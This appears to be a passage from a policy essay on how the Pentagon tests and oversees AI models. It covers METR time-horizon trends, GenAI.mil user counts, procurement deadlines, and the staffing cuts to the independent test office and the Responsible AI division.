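METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long skilled people need for the same tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Most of METR's tasks involve software.

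How useful such a model would be to a staff officer depends on how quickly the officer can check its work. If a model writes a program in ten minutes and a test shows at once whether the program runs, a success rate of 50 percent saves a lot of time. If it writes an assessment of what an enemy commander intends, checking the assessment may take the officer as long as writing it, and the officer might not discover a mistake until the enemy attacks.

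An operational test could measure this directly. Two groups of ordinary staff officers would receive the same military problem, but only one group would have the model. Other officers would play the enemy, planting false reports and cutting the network for part of the exercise. Judges would score both plans without knowing which group wrote which. The Pentagon does not seem to have published results from a test like this for GenAI.mil.

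Testers would also need a standard to test against. The Army specified how long the Sergeant York should run between failures, but a general-purpose model usually comes without such a standard. GAO asked ten parts of the department about one use of AI each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), four said that none of their requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the results. The survey is too small to represent all 378 uses.

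Hegseth's strategy calls for replacing long trials with "continuous field experimentation," in which operators get a tool early and report back within days. Project Maven improved in a similar way, and people who use a tool in their work are better judges of it than a company's engineers. But Maven's users could see from a picture that the software had marked a rock by mistake. Errors in a fluent summary of a 200-page document are harder to spot, especially for someone who has not read the document.

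Frontier models also keep changing. In the Anthropic case, the appeals court remarked that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber," because companies retrain them for each new version. A test of one version is therefore weaker evidence about the next version than about the one tested.

### Deadlines set before the evidence

Hegseth ordered his AI office to get the newest models to users within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. A five-week operational test would miss that deadline. The seven projects had six months to produce a first demonstration. The strategy also lists "test and evaluation and certification" among possible "blockers," and it lets a board that meets monthly waive any requirement not set by law.

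The Sergeant York's contract options also came due on fixed dates, but they committed the Army to buying guns. An office that dislikes a new AI model can go back to the old one the same afternoon. Hegseth also told program managers to build systems from replaceable parts, which makes mistakes easier to correct. The AI deadlines are for delivering models and demonstrating them. Nobody promised that a model would be able to plan a campaign by July, whereas DARPA had promised a vehicle that could cross open country.

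ChatGPT reached the US military about two months later than OpenAI had expected, which suggests that the deadlines are not absolute. It followed months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). Security testing checks whether a system protects data, but reveals little about whether its answers are right.

Hurrying is a fairly small risk for office software but a much larger one for agents that help run strikes, because a strike can't be undone.

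### Counting users

The published evidence for GenAI.mil's success is mostly the department's own user counts. In June, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reported 1.5 million "daily users." In September, James Mazol, Michael's deputy, said that 1.7 million people had used the platform, about 500,000 of them nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). The June figure was therefore probably total users, mislabeled as daily users.

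That same week, Graham (2026) reported an even higher number in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. A platform cannot have more users in one week than it has had in total, so one of the figures must be out of date or count something else, such as visits.

Even the lowest figure shows that many people find the models useful, since half a million people rarely use a useless tool every day. This is stronger evidence than a pilot's claim to have hit a truck. But leaders have also told staff to use the models. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, writes that Michael encouraged their use. If officials also use the models to draft reports on weapons, an unnoticed mistake could reach the members of Congress who rely on those reports to judge programs.

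Hegseth's strategy makes counting more important because decisions about which AI tools to fund will rest "principally" on measures of usage and mission impact. Usage is easy to count but impact is not, so usage may end up being treated as a measure of impact. Similarly, Seventh Air Force counted trucks in Laos partly because it could not count the supplies that got through.

Measuring the error rate would not be expensive. By checking a random sample of 400 answers, experts could estimate the share with serious errors to within about five percentage points, even if the platform had produced many millions of answers. The hard part would be finding people qualified to judge answers on everything from contract law to engine repair.

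### How doubt can become an underestimate

Discounting every claim about what a system could do would have worked for the Sergeant York and the Patriot, because those systems changed little while people argued about them. It works less well for frontier AI models, which improve quickly, though an official who knew the nine cases well might decide to do it anyway.

METR estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, and the time horizon of current models is about three times as long as in a six-month-old test result. Suppose a company announces that its model can do 20-hour tasks, and a skeptical official cuts the figure in half. Even if the official is right, public models will reach 20 hours within four months if the trend continues. With the 75 percent discount that intelligence agencies applied to truck counts, it would take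 about seven months.

Doubts about whether a model will work in field conditions last longer than doubts about its test scores. Progress on software tasks will not by itself show that a model can handle an enemy who plants false reports, or work when its link to a data center is down. An official with limited time would do better to ask what conditions a model was tested in than to argue about its score. Progress on software tasks may also not continue at the same rate, and METR's tasks cover only some of what the Pentagon wants models to do.

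Officials can also try frontier models themselves, which Caspar Weinberger could hardly have done with the Sergeant York. An officer who knows logistics can give a model last month's supply problem and judge the answer. The result is real evidence, and it may correct claims that overstate or understate what the model can do. But this is closer to a demonstration than a test, because the officer picks the problem, tries it once or twice, and already knows the answer.

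It can also mislead people into expecting too little. The model on an office portal may not be the strongest available, especially if Stanley's staff choose smaller models to save computing power. Someone who tried a chatbot in 2024 and found it foolish may still judge AI by that experience.

Officials have no access to the most capable models. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones. During the Cold War, people outside a weapons program could often assume that the secret version was no better than the advertised one. With these AI models, the public product is a poor guide because it is weaker than what the companies hold. Officials have to rely on the companies' own accounts of their unreleased models, which is a reason to value the evaluators now working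 inside the companies.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a position between dismissing AI and expecting superintelligence to remake society soon. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organizations will change more slowly and that this will set the pace of AI's effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones.

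Much of the defense record supports them. Replicator's drones were easier to buy than to coordinate, and Ukraine needed workshops and thousands of trained pilots before cheap drones mattered. Their chasm would also explain why models may do well at writing code for the Pentagon but badly at judging an enemy's intentions. However, Andrea and Mauro Gilli used a similar argument to predict that armed drones would spread slowly, and civilian manufacturers proved them partly wrong. METR also finds that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. Slow organizations are a good reason to doubt that AI will transform armies by a given date, but they are weak evidence about what the models can do.

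### Independent testing after the cuts

The best-supported remedy for overrating a system is a realistic test by people who do not depend on its success. An operational test and a separate verdict from the independent test office ended the Sergeant York program, which Army leaders still wanted to continue. But the same office found Predator ineffective in 2001, shortly before the drone proved very useful. Testers judge a system against the job they have in mind, so they are better at catching inflated claims than at noticing a new use.

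In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the test office. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, he called some of its work "redundant" and said the office was slowing weapons deliveries to troops. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of authorized civilian posts before and after the cuts.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
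|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

By January 2026 the office had regained some posts but still had only about half as many as before the cuts. The number of programs it oversees also fell, for several reasons, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The number of programs per civilian post still rose, from about three before the cuts to nearly four afterwards.

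Staff told GAO that they now handle more programs, some in fields they do not know. They thought this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with unrecorded faults. GAO did not report a case of this happening, and the staff were not neutral, since they had seen colleagues lose their jobs. Their account is still plausible, because someone who knows ships will probably miss things when assessing a missile.

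Testers worry most about the fast route for buying weapons. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports that in February the testing office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 active programs on that route, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of them. Staff feared that the services could use the route to avoid some tests.

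### The AI oversight office

Since 2022 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office has had a Responsible AI Division, whose job includes assessing and monitoring AI systems so that troops can trust them. By February 2026 the division had filled three of its ten authorized posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). A working group that coordinates this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which summarizes GAO's October report. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on generative AI.

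In August 2025 the department also moved the AI office down a level, so that its head now reports to an under secretary instead of the deputy secretary. Some analysts feared that the move would bury the office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. Andrew Mapes, one of the office's senior officials, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had let the office "move much more quickly." Both could be right, because an office can deliver models faster while losing the authority to delay them.

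GAO recommended that the AI office write down the working group's duties and address the staff shortage, and the department agreed. The shortage is an old problem. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had already reported that the department could not fully identify its AI workforce.

### Other remedies

Testing in small, repeated rounds suits models that change every few months better than one large trial does. GAO recommends bringing in testers early and collecting users' comments throughout development, practices it took from leading companies. It found that the Pentagon's rules for buying software partly followed these practices, while the rules for its most expensive weapons mostly did not. Maven and the X-62A flights partly support this approach, but it works only if somebody keeps the results, including the failures.

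Failing to retain lessons is a separate weakness. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) recommended that federal agencies collect and apply what they learn from buying AI. The Pentagon could go further and have officials write down what they expect a model to do before they buy it, then compare that with its later performance. No defense organization seems to have tried this on a large scale, so the evidence for it is indirect and comes mainly from Bent Flyvbjerg's comparison of forecasts with results for transport projects.

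A written forecast would also expose officials who expected too little, which test reports and audits rarely do.
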